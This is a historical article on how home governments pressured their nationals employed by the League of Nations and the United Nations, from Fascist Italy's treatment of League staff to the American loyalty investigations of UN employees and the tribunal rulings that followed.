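# Home-Government Pressure on Nationals Employed by International Organizations

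## An official who answers to no government, 1919–1946

International officials work for organizations such as the United Nations. They answer only to the organization for their official work and promise to take no instructions from any government, but each remains a citizen of some state. Conflict arises when that state's government, known as the home government, wants something the organization has not asked for, such as information, a show of loyalty or a resignation. Governments have pressed their nationals in this way since the 1920s, when the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, built the first large international staff. An international body to develop advanced AI, or to verify limits on it, would put its scientists and inspectors in the same position.

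### Giuseppe Rocca's two employers

Giuseppe Rocca, an Italian statistician, joined the League's Economic and Financial Section in Geneva in November 1923 and prepared its *Monthly Bulletin of Statistics*. He had a 21-year contract but was still an employee, on leave, of the Italian Ministry of National Economy. In September 1926 he went with a Cuban delegate to visit Francesco Saverio Nitti, a former Italian prime minister living in exile in France. Bernardo Attolico, the senior Italian on the League's staff, heard about the visit and accused Rocca of political misbehaviour. He ordered Rocca to Rome to explain himself, but Rocca refused.

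The historian Tollardo (2014), in *Italy and the League of Nations*, used League, Italian and French archives to reconstruct what followed. By Rocca's account, Attolico threatened him, his colleagues and his family. On 15 March 1927 Corrado Gini, who was to be his chief at a new statistical institute in Rome, handed him a letter that would supposedly end the quarrel. Rocca signed it without reading it, and it turned out to be his resignation from the League. At the end of May he took a week's leave, travelled to Cherbourg and sailed for North America, about two weeks before his passport expired. Eric Drummond, the League's Secretary-General, ended his contract on 8 June without convening the disciplinary committee. Rocca wrote from Toronto to ask for his job back, and the League refused. He then appealed to the League's new administrative tribunal, a court for staff complaints against the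 organization, but it could not hear complaints about decisions made before 1 January 1928.

Much of this account comes from Rocca, who had a broken contract to explain. But a Fascist colleague, Giuseppe Righetti, wrote to Rome in February 1927 that he had repeatedly told Rocca what would happen if he kept resisting. Drummond also knew about the pressure, and three weeks before the resignation he told his deputy to keep the matter confidential because "the slightest publicity might do incalculable harm". It is less clear how far Rome directed the campaign. Rocca thought Attolico and Gini were acting out of zeal and not on orders, and Dino Grandi, the under-secretary at the Italian foreign ministry, wrote that nobody would harm Rocca if he cleared himself.

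In none of this did anyone ask Rocca to change a figure in the *Bulletin*. The pressure bore on his politics and his whereabouts, and it worked through things the League did not control. A home government has roughly six such levers:

- consent to the appointment, which it can require by law and later withdraw;
- the official's future career, since a ministry can recall an employee on leave or decline to take him back;
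- pay, as when the Italian foreign ministry in 1938 roughly matched the League salaries of nationals who came home;
- the passport, whose expiry date set Rocca's timetable;
- the family, which Attolico threatened in Rocca's case;
- criminal law, which can make it an offence to stay in the post.

### From national secretaries to an international staff

The League might well have had no independent staff. Its founding treaty, the Covenant, provided for a Secretary-General and "such secretaries and staff as may be required", but had no rule about whom they served. Sir Maurice Hankey, the British official to whom the Allies first offered the post of Secretary-General, planned for nine national secretaries. Each would have had a staff from his own country, and the nine secretaries would have taken turns as secretary to the League's Council. Hammarskjöld (1961), the second UN Secretary-General,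 noted in *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* that this plan followed the practice of the prewar international bureaux, which worked with officials on loan from member governments. Rocca's difficulty could hardly have arisen under Hankey's plan, because a national secretary who received an order from his capital would have carried it out.

Drummond, who took the job after 19 years in the British Foreign Office, hired an international staff instead. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, set out the principle in a report of May 1920, which the Universal Rights Group's *The independence of the international civil service 1919-2019* reproduces in part. Balfour wrote that members of the secretariat, once appointed, were "no longer the servants of the country of which they are citizens" but became "for the time being" servants of the League only. The words "for the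 time being" weaken the principle considerably, since an official who leaves the League will usually need a career somewhere else.

Drummond also kept his staff out of politics. Hammarskjöld traced this to the British civil service, whose members left political choices to ministers and could therefore serve any government. League officials were to do the preparatory work for decisions and then carry them out, and Drummond never addressed the League's Assembly. This principle also protected the staff, because a government has less reason to pressure an official who decides nothing controversial.

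In practice, nationality still counted. The League's most senior posts passed by unwritten rule from one national of a great power to the next. Alexander Loveday, Rocca's superior, later complained that Italy "did insist and was allowed to insist" on naming a Fascist Party member to its senior post. Many Italian, German and Japanese officials, and some Scandinavians, also stayed on their home ministries' staff lists without the Secretary-General's official knowledge. Egon Ranshofen-Wertheimer, a former League official whom Tollardo quotes, thought such people worked "with one eye constantly on the pleasure of their governments". The Scandinavian cases caused no trouble, because those governments' policies never clashed with the League's aims.

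In April 1927 the British government told Parliament that the League made all its appointments without reference to London, according to Hansard (1927), the parliamentary record. Italians saw this doctrine as convenient for Britain. That same month the League's clerical division had 125 British, 81 French and 14 Italian members, though the need for native speakers of English and French explains much of the gap. An August 1930 press report, *League of Nations*, described an Italian attack on "Anglo-French hegemony" in the secretariat and on the British idea that officials owed their governments nothing. The Italians argued that specialists did not want to spend their lives in an international bureaucracy, and that permanent posts would protect mediocre people whom nobody could remove. The point about mediocrity has some merit, but Italy was objecting to independence itself, and an official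 who needs his government's goodwill for his next job cannot easily refuse its requests.

### Italian and German staff under dictatorship

An incident on 11 June 1926 was an early test of Drummond's willingness to enforce the principle. Geneva socialists, anarchists and Italian exiles had gathered in a hall in the Plainpalais district to commemorate Giacomo Matteotti, an Italian deputy whom Fascists had murdered two years before. Local Fascists broke up the meeting. People threw chairs, somebody fired a gun, and the Swiss police arrested 17 Fascists. Five senior Italian officials of the League took part, three of whom were also employed by the Italian state at the time. One of the five, Captain Ugo Leone, who worked on disarmament, told the League's inquiry that he had asked himself whether a League official should attend, and had decided that international solidarity did not abolish the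 idea of the nation.

The inquiry found that the five had broken a staff circular on political controversy. It recommended a reprimand but no punishment, and Drummond told the men that their conduct had been "imprudent". Attolico, who should have chaired the inquiry, had stepped aside, and its one Italian member, Pietro Stoppani, did not sign the report. Tollardo interprets this as Drummond putting good relations with the League's third most powerful member ahead of the working of his own staff. Drummond's handling of Rocca a year later supports that interpretation.

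Attolico's successor, Giacomo Paulucci di Calboli, came to Geneva in March 1927 straight from running Mussolini's private office. Grandi instructed him in writing to stay in touch with Rome and to draw non-Fascist Italians closer so that he could watch them better. Tollardo names eight new Italian officials from Paulucci's term, and all eight belonged to the Fascist Party.

In the same spring Mussolini's government drafted a permission law. The Spectator (1927) gave the bill's terms on 7 May, from extracts in the *Manchester Guardian*. Italians would need the government's consent to work for the League, and the government could revoke it "at any time without any reason being given". Anyone who failed to obtain consent or ignored its withdrawal would face heavy penalties. The bill covered Italians in every kind of foreign institution, including schools, so the League was an incidental target.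 The Spectator thought it would make each Italian "an Italian agent first and an employee of the League second". A government with this power does not need to give officials orders about their work, because they know it can withdraw its permission at any time. Democratic Italy has kept a much narrower rule that applies only to public employees. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *Legge 27 luglio 1962, n. 1114* (1962), as later amended, requires them to obtain authorization before leaving their posts for an international body.

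The League responded by requiring every new official from 1932, from director to messenger, to make and sign a declaration of loyalty before starting work. Officials promised to let only the League's interests guide their conduct, and neither to ask for nor to accept instructions from a government or anyone else outside the secretariat. Staff regulations already imposed these duties, so only the personal promise was new. The oath had little effect on the Italian staff, whose international loyalty Tollardo calls a farce. Alberto Berio, who took it in 1934, later described it as an unnatural effort to create a new kind of man who would forget his country.

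The League did better in a dispute over an appointment that autumn. Mussolini wanted Giacinto Auriti, his ambassador in Vienna, to succeed Paulucci, and Rome publicized the choice before Drummond had agreed to it. Drummond refused, on the ground that the Covenant gave the Secretary-General the power to make appointments. Mussolini then accepted Massimo Pilotti, a jurist whom Drummond had suggested. The Secretary-General could win when a government publicly broke a clear rule over a post he had not yet filled. Pressure on an official already in post was private, and Drummond had no comparable rule to cite against it.

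Italy left the League in December 1937 and told its nationals to leave too. The Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper, reported from Geneva in *No Pressure* (1937) that the Italian consulate had assembled the remaining officials and asked them to resign. They were told that there would be no pressure, but that those who stayed "would have to take the consequences". On 2 February 1938 the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, told the Commons that the League had listed 31 Italians the previous October, and that five had since left and five more had given notice (Hansard, 1938). Tollardo finds that most Italians eventually complied, and she gives practical concerns more weight than ideology. The foreign ministry found jobs for those who returned, while several clerks and typists with families in Geneva stayed. *The Determinants of 'International Men'* (Kim and Gray, 2025), a working paper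 on League and International Labour Organization staff in the Second World War, argues that national loyalties draw away those who had valued the organization mainly for professional gain. The Italian evidence suggests that job offers at home also drew some officials away.

Stoppani was the only senior Italian to refuse. He wrote to Mussolini on 4 January 1938 that his work was technical and that he had no reasonable chance of an equivalent post in Italy. He was 58, had lived abroad for some thirty years, had never joined the party and was a little over a year from a League pension. Rome could do little to him except warn the Bulgarian government, before he went there on a League mission, that he was a very unwelcome person. Courage no doubt played a part, but Rome had almost none of the leverage over him that it had used on Rocca, because his income, friends and prospects were all outside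 Italy.

In October 1933 Germany gave notice that it was leaving the League, yet Eden's figures still included 11 Germans four years later. Either the German government had not ordered all its nationals to leave or some had not obeyed. Hammarskjöld nevertheless cited the behaviour of German and Italian Fascists together as the League's main evidence that national pressure could weaken international loyalty.

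### The Charter's clauses

In San Francisco in 1945, the drafters of the United Nations Charter put the League's staff rule into the treaty itself. China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States jointly proposed what became Article 100, and the conference accepted it unanimously.

The first paragraph of Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority "in the performance of their duties". They must also avoid any action that might reflect on their position as officials responsible only to the organization. The second paragraph binds the member states, each of which undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of the staff's responsibilities and "not to seek to influence them in the discharge of their responsibilities". The League's Covenant had no counterpart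 to the second paragraph, so Italy broke no promise by having Attolico ask, although Rocca would have broken his League declaration by obeying.

The second paragraph, however, prohibits only influence on how officials carry out their responsibilities. A government that investigates a national's private politics, recalls him to a ministry or lets his passport lapse can therefore say that it has not interfered with his official work, though an official who sees the effect on his career may doubt this.

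Article 101 of the Charter leaves appointments to the Secretary-General, without the approval by a council of states that the Covenant had required. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976), an article in an American law journal, notes that the General Assembly has since reserved the right to elect or confirm certain senior officials, including the High Commissioner for Refugees, and doubts that the Charter permits this. For other staff, Article 101(3) makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration", with due regard to recruiting on a wide geographical basis, and does not list the home government's confidence as a criterion.

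At the Preparatory Commission, which met in London in 1945 to work out how the organization would run, one delegation proposed adding a requirement that the candidate's government consent to each appointment. It argued that the secretariat could not function without governments' confidence, and that officials would be fully international once in post. The great majority of states rejected the proposal. According to Hammarskjöld, they thought any such right would let governments put political pressure on the Secretary-General indirectly. Mussolini's bill illustrates the danger, although it went further by letting the government withdraw its consent.

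Article 105(2), which deals with courts and police, gives officials the privileges and immunities "necessary for the independent exercise of their functions". Hammarskjöld recalled that delegates at San Francisco foresaw a clash between an official and his own country, and meant the immunity to protect him from pressure by individual governments, including his own. A separate 1946 convention set out the details.

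The Charter also gave governments more reason to pressure their nationals on the staff. Article 98 allows the political organs to assign tasks to the Secretary-General, and Article 99 lets him raise threats to peace on his own initiative. These powers required UN staff to do political work that Drummond's staff had avoided.

### What the oath forbids and what it leaves alone

Since 1946, United Nations staff have taken an oath of independence modeled on the League's. The official promises to act with only the organization's interests in view, and not to seek or accept instructions about the performance of his or her duties from any government or other outside source. The words about duties, which were not in the League's text, make the promise narrower and easier to keep, since every state instructs its citizens to do many things, such as paying tax or answering a summons.

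Asking for an instruction and accepting one are both breaches, so it does not matter who makes the first approach. An official can also commit misconduct without receiving an order. In a 1980s case from the United Nations survey, a staff member circulated an unofficial early version of a government's proposal to colleagues without saying where it came from. The Secretary-General censured him in writing for letting himself become a channel between a delegation and the secretariat, and the staff member challenged the censure before the administrative tribunal.

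The oath does not require an official to give up his nationality or his private beliefs. He keeps his passport, his vote and his duties as a citizen, and staff regulations have long allowed him to keep his national sentiments and his political and religious convictions, so long as he shows reserve in public. Answering Soviet critics in 1961, Hammarskjöld granted that there was "no neutral man" but insisted that a person of integrity could still carry out neutral action.

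Only the organization can punish an official who breaks the oath. The Secretary-General may impose anything from a written censure to summary dismissal, and the official may appeal to the tribunal. The oath creates no duty for the home government, which is not a party to it, and gives the official no defence in a court at home. The government's duty comes from Article 100(2), which sets no penalty for a breach. The Secretary-General can protest and report the matter to the General Assembly. In the 1980s, when violations of staff immunities were rising, the Assembly repeatedly asked the Secretary-General to take the matter up personally.

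### Secondment, functional immunity and waiver

Secondment is a legal term that recurs in disputes between a government and an organization over the same person. It means that a government lends an employee to an organization for a fixed time, with a right to return to the old post. The government keeps control of what happens to the employee afterwards. In 1945 the Preparatory Commission doubted that officials could put the international interest first if they were "merely detached temporarily from national administrations and dependent upon them for their future".

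Functional immunity protects officials from national courts only for what they say or do in an official capacity. It would have covered Rocca's *Bulletin* but not his visit to Nitti.

Waiver is a decision by the organization's executive head (its Secretary-General or Director-General) to lift an official's immunity in a given case. The immunity belongs to the organization, so the official can neither give it up nor insist on keeping it.

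## American loyalty investigations of United Nations staff, 1949–1953

In the autumn of 1949 the US State Department began to tell Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General of the United Nations, which Americans on his staff it suspected of being Communists. Until then the United States had neither recommended its citizens for UN posts nor cleared them, and it had argued for giving the Secretary-General a free hand over his staff. Matthews (1953) described the new arrangement in a secret circular to 62 American posts abroad, *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*. The department commented adversely on some employees and candidates, but only very briefly, because it could not release the classified information behind the comments. Lie believed at the time that he had no authority to dismiss anyone for being a Communist, so when he ended the employment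 of an American Communist, he relied on some other power in the staff regulations.

An official who lost his job this way had little chance of answering the accusation, since the stated reason was different. Lie could not test the accusation either. The arrangement may have breached Article 100 of the Charter, under which Lie had undertaken not to seek instructions from any government. A comment on someone's politics is information rather than an instruction, but Lie had almost nothing to go on except the department's opinion, and acting on an opinion he could not check came close to following an instruction.

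It is not clear who proposed the arrangement. Matthews presented it as the department's response to its own worries about infiltration. The National Archives' *Classification 138*, a guide to the FBI's files on the subject, reports that Lie asked for clearances as early as 1949, despite objections from the Soviet Union, Canada and staff groups. The editors of the State Department's published records found no documents on the arrangement, and in 1953 the department's own officials were trying to work out how it had begun.

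Lie's relations with his staff were already poor. According to the United Nations record of a debate on 31 March 1953, a hostile delegate accused him of dismissing three members of the elected Staff Committee, including its chairman and secretary, by the end of 1950. There is no proof that the State Department's comments led to those dismissals. But once staff learned of such comments, they had reason to suspect that any unexplained dismissal of an American was due to them.

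### The grand jury and the Senate hearings

In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York, which heard evidence in private and could bring charges, began to investigate Communist infiltration of the secretariat. The Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee opened hearings in the city in early October. Its acting chairman, Senator Herbert O'Conor of Maryland, promised to keep out of UN affairs. Finkelstein, in *Plate Glass and Politics*, a column in the Harvard student newspaper, called this assurance "little more than paper thin". When Lie told staff to keep silent about official UN business, O'Conor complained that he was obstructing the subcommittee. However, the staff regulations already forbade officials to disclose unpublished information learned through their work.

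Some of the American witnesses invoked their Fifth Amendment right not to give evidence against themselves, refusing to answer questions about espionage and about past or present membership of the Communist Party. Lie suspended them or put them on leave, consulted a panel of lawyers, and then dismissed them.

On 13 November 1952, while the lawyers were still at work, Abraham Feller, an American who was the UN's chief legal counsel, killed himself. Lie blamed the strain of the investigations. Edvard Hambro, the registrar of the International Court of Justice, thought Feller had been over-nervous, perhaps because he had taken on more work after a senior colleague retired. Both explanations may be right. Hambro accepted that the United States had "a perfect right" to inquire into the loyalty of any American, but added that employees of an international organization were "not only American citizens".

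The inquiries produced many suspects but no criminal charges. Time magazine wrote that some 50 American Communists or suspected Communists had found jobs in the secretariat, where about 2,000 Americans worked. The grand jury indicted nobody, but it issued a presentment, a public statement of its findings, which criticized both the UN and the State Department. A second grand jury took over in January 1953. Hammarskjöld, who succeeded Lie that April, told the General Assembly in a report of 2 November that the second jury had made no indictment or presentment so far (United Nations, 1953).

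The number who lost their jobs is less certain. In August 1953 the UN's administrative tribunal decided the appeals of 21 former American staff and found for 11 of them. Twenty-one is therefore a reasonable minimum, although some of the 21 may have lost their posts for reasons unconnected with the inquiries. Other staff may have left before they could be dismissed. In *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*, a history of the parallel programme for US government employees, Handler (2026) finds that firings there were surprisingly rare but that many officials resigned to avoid interrogation about their politics.

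Some suspects may have been guilty even though none were charged, since espionage is hard to prove and the witnesses had refused to talk. But American investigators later checked the whole American staff and, according to the National Archives, found very few people with Communist affiliations.

### The Commission of Jurists

Lie appointed his panel of lawyers on 20 October 1952, according to the catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General [concerning staff members of United States nationality]* (1952). Its members were William D. Mitchell, who had been US Attorney General under President Hoover; Sir Edwin Herbert, who had run part of Britain's wartime censorship; and P. Veldekens, a Belgian professor of law. They reported unanimously at the end of November.

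The jurists' main advice was that Lie should not hire or keep an American if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the person had been, was, or was "likely to be" engaged in espionage or subversion against the United States. According to Time, they considered active membership in the US Communist Party enough for dismissal. They also thought that an official who invoked the Fifth Amendment on such questions had breached the duty to avoid conduct that reflects badly on an international official. They wanted the United States to give the Secretary-General the information he needed to decide, and all member states to recognize that the decision was his alone.

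Critics objected to several steps in the jurists' reasoning, including the special position it gave the host state. *U.N. Judgment Day*, a partisan tract that relays an analysis from the *New York Times*, summarizes the jurists as holding that the United States, as host, could insist on the removal of any staff member in the country, American or not, whom it considered disloyal or subversive. Articles 100 and 101 of the Charter make no such exception for a host. Four Canadian professors wrote to the *Canadian Bar Review* that there should be "no automatic transfer of national standards" of employability to the United Nations. The jurists were addressing a real problem, since a spy with a UN job in New York is a danger mainly to the United States. But American courts could already try an American official for espionage, and the dispute was about people whom no prosecutor could charge.

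The words "likely to be" added to the difficulty because they allowed staff to be dismissed on a prediction. In practice, the evidence for that prediction would be a person's past associations. Matthews confirmed that past activities would weigh heavily in American findings.

The inference from silence was even weaker. An innocent witness could have good reason to invoke the Fifth Amendment, because Communist Party leaders had recently gone to prison for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government, and a truthful answer about membership might help a prosecutor. A witness who admitted his own membership also risked being compelled to answer further questions. In *Rogers v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court held that a woman who had admitted holding a party office could no longer refuse to say who had taken over its records. Some witnesses may have kept silent to protect friends.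 Lie did not accept such reasons, and he told the Assembly in March 1953 that nobody who invoked the Fifth Amendment to avoid answering questions about subversive activity should remain in the secretariat.

According to Matthews, India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France showed considerable reservations about the opinion, and some delegates said privately that it would leave staff so subject to their own governments that the UN could not keep an independent secretariat. Britain avoided taking a side. Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden told the Commons that the initiative rested with Lie, according to Hansard's *Secretariat Jurists Report*. On 18 December Lie asked the General Assembly for advice on the accused employees, and the Soviet Union called the request "rather bizarre", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Ike May Speak Before Solons About Program* (1952).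 The Assembly postponed the debate until the new year.

### Executive Order 10422

President Truman did not wait for that debate. On 9 January 1953, eleven days before he left office, he signed an order that set up a permanent system for investigating Americans at the UN. The Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* gives the original text, under which a case went through these steps:

1. The Secretary-General sent the State Department the name and identifying details of each American employee or candidate.
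2. The Civil Service Commission, which oversaw federal employment, searched the files of the FBI, military intelligence, other agencies and congressional committees. It also consulted local police, schools, former employers and the person's referees.
3. If this turned up "derogatory information", meaning information that counted against the person under the order's loyalty standard, the FBI carried out a full field investigation. Internationally recruited staff had to undergo the FBI investigation whatever the files contained.
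4. If the FBI's report contained derogatory information, the person could have a hearing before a regional loyalty board and could appeal to a national Loyalty Review Board.
5. The board's finding went through the State Department to the Secretary-General, with reasons "in such detail as security considerations permit". He then decided whether to employ or keep the person.

The State Department could also send the Secretary-General derogatory information before the hearing, so that he could consider suspending the employee in the meantime. An official might therefore lose his work, at least temporarily, over allegations he had not yet had a chance to answer.

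The boards had to decide whether, on all the evidence, there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government. Such a doubt counted against the employee, who in effect had to remove it, whereas in a criminal trial reasonable doubt requires acquittal. A finding of no reasonable doubt amounted to a loyalty clearance.

The order listed the kinds of conduct that a board could consider:

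- sabotage or espionage, or knowingly associating with spies or saboteurs;
- treason, sedition, or advocacy of either;
- advocacy of revolution or violence to change the constitutional form of government;
- unauthorized disclosure of confidential US information in circumstances that suggested disloyalty;
- serving another government's interests while previously employed by the United States;
- membership of, or "sympathetic association" with, an organization that the Attorney General had designated as totalitarian, fascist, communist or subversive.

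The last ground was much broader than the others because it required no act against the United States and covered people who had never joined any organization. None of the grounds concerned how well an official did his work for the UN or whether he had kept his oath to it.

The boards and the standard came from the loyalty programme Truman created for federal employees in 1947. In April 1953 President Eisenhower replaced that programme and abolished its boards, so the UN order needed new ones. He amended the order on 2 June and again in 1958, and later presidents amended it in 1975 and 1978. The National Archives' *Executive Order 10422* (1953) marks which parts each amendment changed, and The American Presidency Project's *Executive Order 11890* (1975) gives the full text of President Ford's amendment.

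| Amendment | Main changes |
|---|---|
| June 1953 | One International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board replaced the regional boards and the appeal body. The text now called its findings "advisory opinions". Staff employed for 90 days or less faced lighter checks. |
| April 1958 | A revised investigation procedure. That year the Bureau of the Budget recommended that the Civil Service Commission do the routine investigations and the FBI only those that turned up derogatory information. |
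| December 1975 | Checks had to comply with the Privacy Act of 1974 and normally covered only federal agencies' files. For minor posts of up to six months, the State Department searched just its own files. Membership counted only for groups that unlawfully used or advocated violence or sought to overthrow the government, and only if the person knowingly shared their aims or took an active part. |
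| December 1978 | The new Office of Personnel Management took over the work of the Civil Service Commission. |

The 1953 board had at least three members, all officials of the Civil Service Commission. It had to give the person under investigation a written statement of the allegations, as far as security allowed, and a hearing at which a lawyer could represent him and cross-examine witnesses. But the board could rely on confidential information that he never saw. Eisenhower kept the "reasonable doubt" test for UN staff even though federal employees now faced a stricter one, under which their employment had to be "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security".

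Truman's order applied directly only to the UN. Other organizations to which the United States belonged were included by arrangement between their executive heads and the State Department. Within three days of becoming Eisenhower's representative at the UN, Henry Cabot Lodge (1953) reported some 2,000 cases at the UN and about 1,500 at the other agencies. In *The United States Representative at the United Nations (Lodge) to the President*, he also urged Eisenhower to support a request to Congress for $1 million to start the work. Rackow (1961), in *The Federal Loyalty Program*, quotes a New York City bar committee that in 1956 put the number of Americans under the programme at more than 3,000.

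Some executive heads cooperated only in part. The International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization would not let the FBI interview their employees or see their files, according to the National Archives. The system depended heavily on the organizations, because the procedure could not properly begin until an executive head sent in names. Lodge had needed Lie's promise to hand over the staff details within a week or ten days. The programme lasted until 1986, when an American court stopped it.

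### The FBI at headquarters

Lie let American investigators work inside the UN building. In the Paris newspaper *Combat* in November 1953, Henri Laugier, a French former Assistant Secretary-General, accused him of letting the United States extend its methods of inquiry to UN staff on the organization's own premises, and of using the jurists' opinion as cover (Laugier 1953). In the French United Nations record of the debate on 31 March 1953, a speaker quoted Norway's delegate as saying that Lie's methods had caused insecurity and fear even among staff who had not been investigated.

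FBI agents also began to question UN staff about matters unrelated to the order. In May 1953 Hammarskjöld drafted confidential guidance on how staff should respond. The draft survives in his papers (United Nations, 1953), with a letter from Constantin Stavropoulos, who was in charge of the legal department. Hammarskjöld understood that nobody had a legal duty to answer the FBI in an interview, but he thought that staff should generally cooperate with the law. He wanted them to refuse questions about unpublished UN business, about their own or colleagues' contacts with their home governments, and, except where possible crimes under American law were involved, about anyone's political or religious views.

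His advisers thought that most of this could not be defended once it was published. Only the refusal to discuss unpublished UN business had a clear basis in the staff regulations. They pointed out that in an espionage case the FBI might legitimately ask about an official's contacts with a foreign government. They also worried that staff would misuse the guidance, because one official had already falsely claimed to have instructions not to say whether he had been to China. Stavropoulos suggested postponing the letter, shortening it, or splitting it into two, one of them confidential.

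Hammarskjöld thought it wrong for international officials to tell the host government about their dealings with their own governments, but he had no rule against it to cite. He had more power over what happened in the UN building, and he ended the FBI's work there during his first year in office.

### Advice or veto

The American government had a serious case for the order. The UN sat in New York, and in the autumn of 1953 about 1,600 of its 3,356 headquarters staff, nearly half, were American, according to Hammarskjöld's report. If some of them spied, the United States would suffer most. The grand jury noted in its presentment, according to Time's *Runaway Jury*, that the Soviet Union could keep an unwanted citizen out of the UN by refusing him a passport. The United States, however, had left the hiring of its nationals to Lie. It also could not easily watch them at work. J. Edgar Hoover,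 the FBI's director, said in November 1953 that the UN's premises had hampered surveillance there. *Alleged Spy Dispute*, a newspaper report of his testimony, adds that his agents had no right to follow Harry Dexter White, a suspected Soviet source in the US Treasury, inside the International Monetary Fund.

The order also left the decision with the Secretary-General. A board needed only a reasonable doubt about an official's loyalty, while the Secretary-General, if he followed the jurists, needed reasonable grounds for believing that the official was or was likely to be engaged in subversion. An official could therefore, in principle, fail the American test and keep his job. According to the United Nations record of the Assembly's debate on 1 April 1953, one delegate made a similar point about Lie's earlier requests, arguing that Lie had asked only for names and information, which he was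 free to use as he saw fit.

The argument about the host state does not account for the order's full scope. Lodge was collecting details of Americans the UN employed abroad, and the order was open to organizations based in Europe, such as the World Health Organization in Geneva. Security in New York cannot explain why a doctor in Geneva needed a loyalty investigation, because the only connection was the doctor's nationality.

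Critics replied that the Secretary-General's freedom to decide was largely nominal, and Matthews's circular is good evidence for their view. He wrote that the department expected and hoped its information would persuade the Secretary-General to reach the same conclusion. He added that the difference between the two tests would "help persuade other Member States" that the United States was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence. Matthews thought that if the Assembly refused an arrangement that removed subversive Americans, Congress would inevitably withhold money or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. A bill already before the Senate carried criminal penalties and resembled the permission law that Mussolini's government had drafted in 1927. Matthews predicted that most member states would support the jurists only if they became convinced that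 nothing else would keep American support for the UN.

A Secretary-General who rejected an adverse finding would have risked his budget for one employee, often without seeing the evidence. Candidates were in a weaker position than staff. The United States had asked Lie not to appoint any more Americans until the order was in full operation. He never publicly agreed, but a candidate whose investigation dragged on could lose a post without any finding.

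Lie's conduct suggests that he gave weight to American clearance. In March 1953 he wrote to the former officials with permanent contracts whom he had dismissed for refusing to answer questions. He offered to consider re-employing any who submitted to investigation under the order, and then to review by a UN advisory panel, and were cleared. Their lawyers refused, arguing that the offer changed the reasons for the dismissals and attached conditions that violated the Charter and their clients' contracts. Lie denied changing the reasons, but he had dismissed the officials for their silence and was now making their return depend partly on American investigators' view of their loyalty. His letters and the lawyers' reply are in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on Personnel Policy* (1953).

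On 1 April the Assembly passed a resolution that restated the Charter's staff rules, expressed confidence that the Secretary-General would respect them, and asked for a further report. It did not mention the jurists or the order. In that report, issued in November, Hammarskjöld distinguished political loyalty from the integrity that the Charter requires. He wrote that a disputed loyalty case might reveal acts that showed a lack of integrity, but that the two did not involve the same considerations. He also asked for wider powers to dismiss permanent staff, including for conduct before they joined the UN, and proposed that an advisory board consider each case first. A Secretary-General with these powers could no longer tell a government that the rules gave him no ground to act, as Lie might have done in 1949.

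When Hammarskjöld reported, the new loyalty board had not yet sent him any opinions, so nobody knew what would happen if he rejected one. The information he had received under the order included criminal convictions and other allegations unrelated to loyalty. A few other governments had also begun to send him derogatory information about their own nationals on his staff.

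## How tribunals and courts ruled on the loyalty programme, 1953–1986

The Americans whom Trygve Lie dismissed appealed to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which the General Assembly had created in 1949. They could not sue the United Nations in an American court because it has immunity there. The tribunal decided 21 of their cases on 21 August 1953, and the outcome depended almost entirely on the kind of contract each person held.

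Ten of the officials had permanent contracts, and all ten won their cases. Lie had followed the jurists' view that an official who invoked the Fifth Amendment was unfit to stay. But the staff regulations let him end a permanent contract only for listed reasons, such as the abolition of the post, poor work or ill health, or as a punishment for misconduct. The tribunal held that poor work referred to an official's work for the UN, not to a refusal to answer a Senate subcommittee. It also held that claiming a constitutional privilege was not the kind of serious misconduct for which Lie could dismiss someone without a disciplinary hearing.

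Eleven had temporary contracts, which Lie could end whenever he thought it was in the UN's interest. Ten of them lost their cases. The tribunal ruled for the eleventh, finding that the dismissal was based on the official's past politics and holding that belonging to a party was not in itself a ground for dismissal.

The tribunal protected permanent staff because of the wording of their contracts. Temporary staff who did the same work and gave the same answers to the same senators could be left without a remedy. The tribunal had no power over the United States and did not rule on whether the American inquiries had breached Article 100 of the Charter.

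None of the 11 employees who won their cases got their jobs back. The tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four of them, but its statute let the Secretary-General refuse if he thought this impossible or inadvisable. Hammarskjöld refused in all four cases, and the tribunal awarded the four money instead. Awards to the 11 totalled $179,420, an average of about $16,300. The largest, $40,000, went to Jack Harris, an anthropologist.

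### The Assembly's attempt to withhold payment

At the end of 1953, Hammarskjöld asked the General Assembly for the money to pay the awards, and the American delegation opposed paying. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly had the right, on any grounds, to refuse to give effect to an award.

In July 1954 the Court advised, by nine votes to three, that the General Assembly had no right to refuse to pay compensation awarded by the tribunal. The American judge, Green Hackworth, was one of the dissenters. In the advisory opinion, *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, the majority reasoned that the Assembly had created a real court and not an advisory committee, since the tribunal's statute made its judgements final. The Secretary-General signs staff contracts on behalf of the whole organization, so a judgement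 on one binds the whole organization, including the Assembly. The Assembly's control of the budget does not entitle it to leave the organization's existing debts unpaid.

The ruling was important for the staff because, if the Assembly could have refused to pay the tribunal's awards, a powerful member state could have used the budget committee to block awards it opposed.

In August 1954 Congress resolved that no American money should go towards the awards. The Assembly then paid them from a special fund financed by the UN's internal tax on staff salaries, so the United States could maintain that it had contributed nothing.

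The Assembly also changed the rules for later cases. In December 1953 it gave Hammarskjöld the wider powers he had requested to dismiss permanent staff, and it capped compensation at two years' salary except in unusual cases. In 1955 it added a procedure, which lasted until 1995, that let member states, among others, ask for the International Court to review a judgement. A government could therefore seek review of a ruling in favour of one of its own nationals.

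### Luther Evans and the UNESCO questionnaire

The 1953 judgements left open whether an executive head could help a home government investigate his staff. That question arose at UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organization in Paris, whose American staff received the loyalty questionnaire in 1953. Luther Evans, an American and a former Librarian of Congress, became its Director-General that July.

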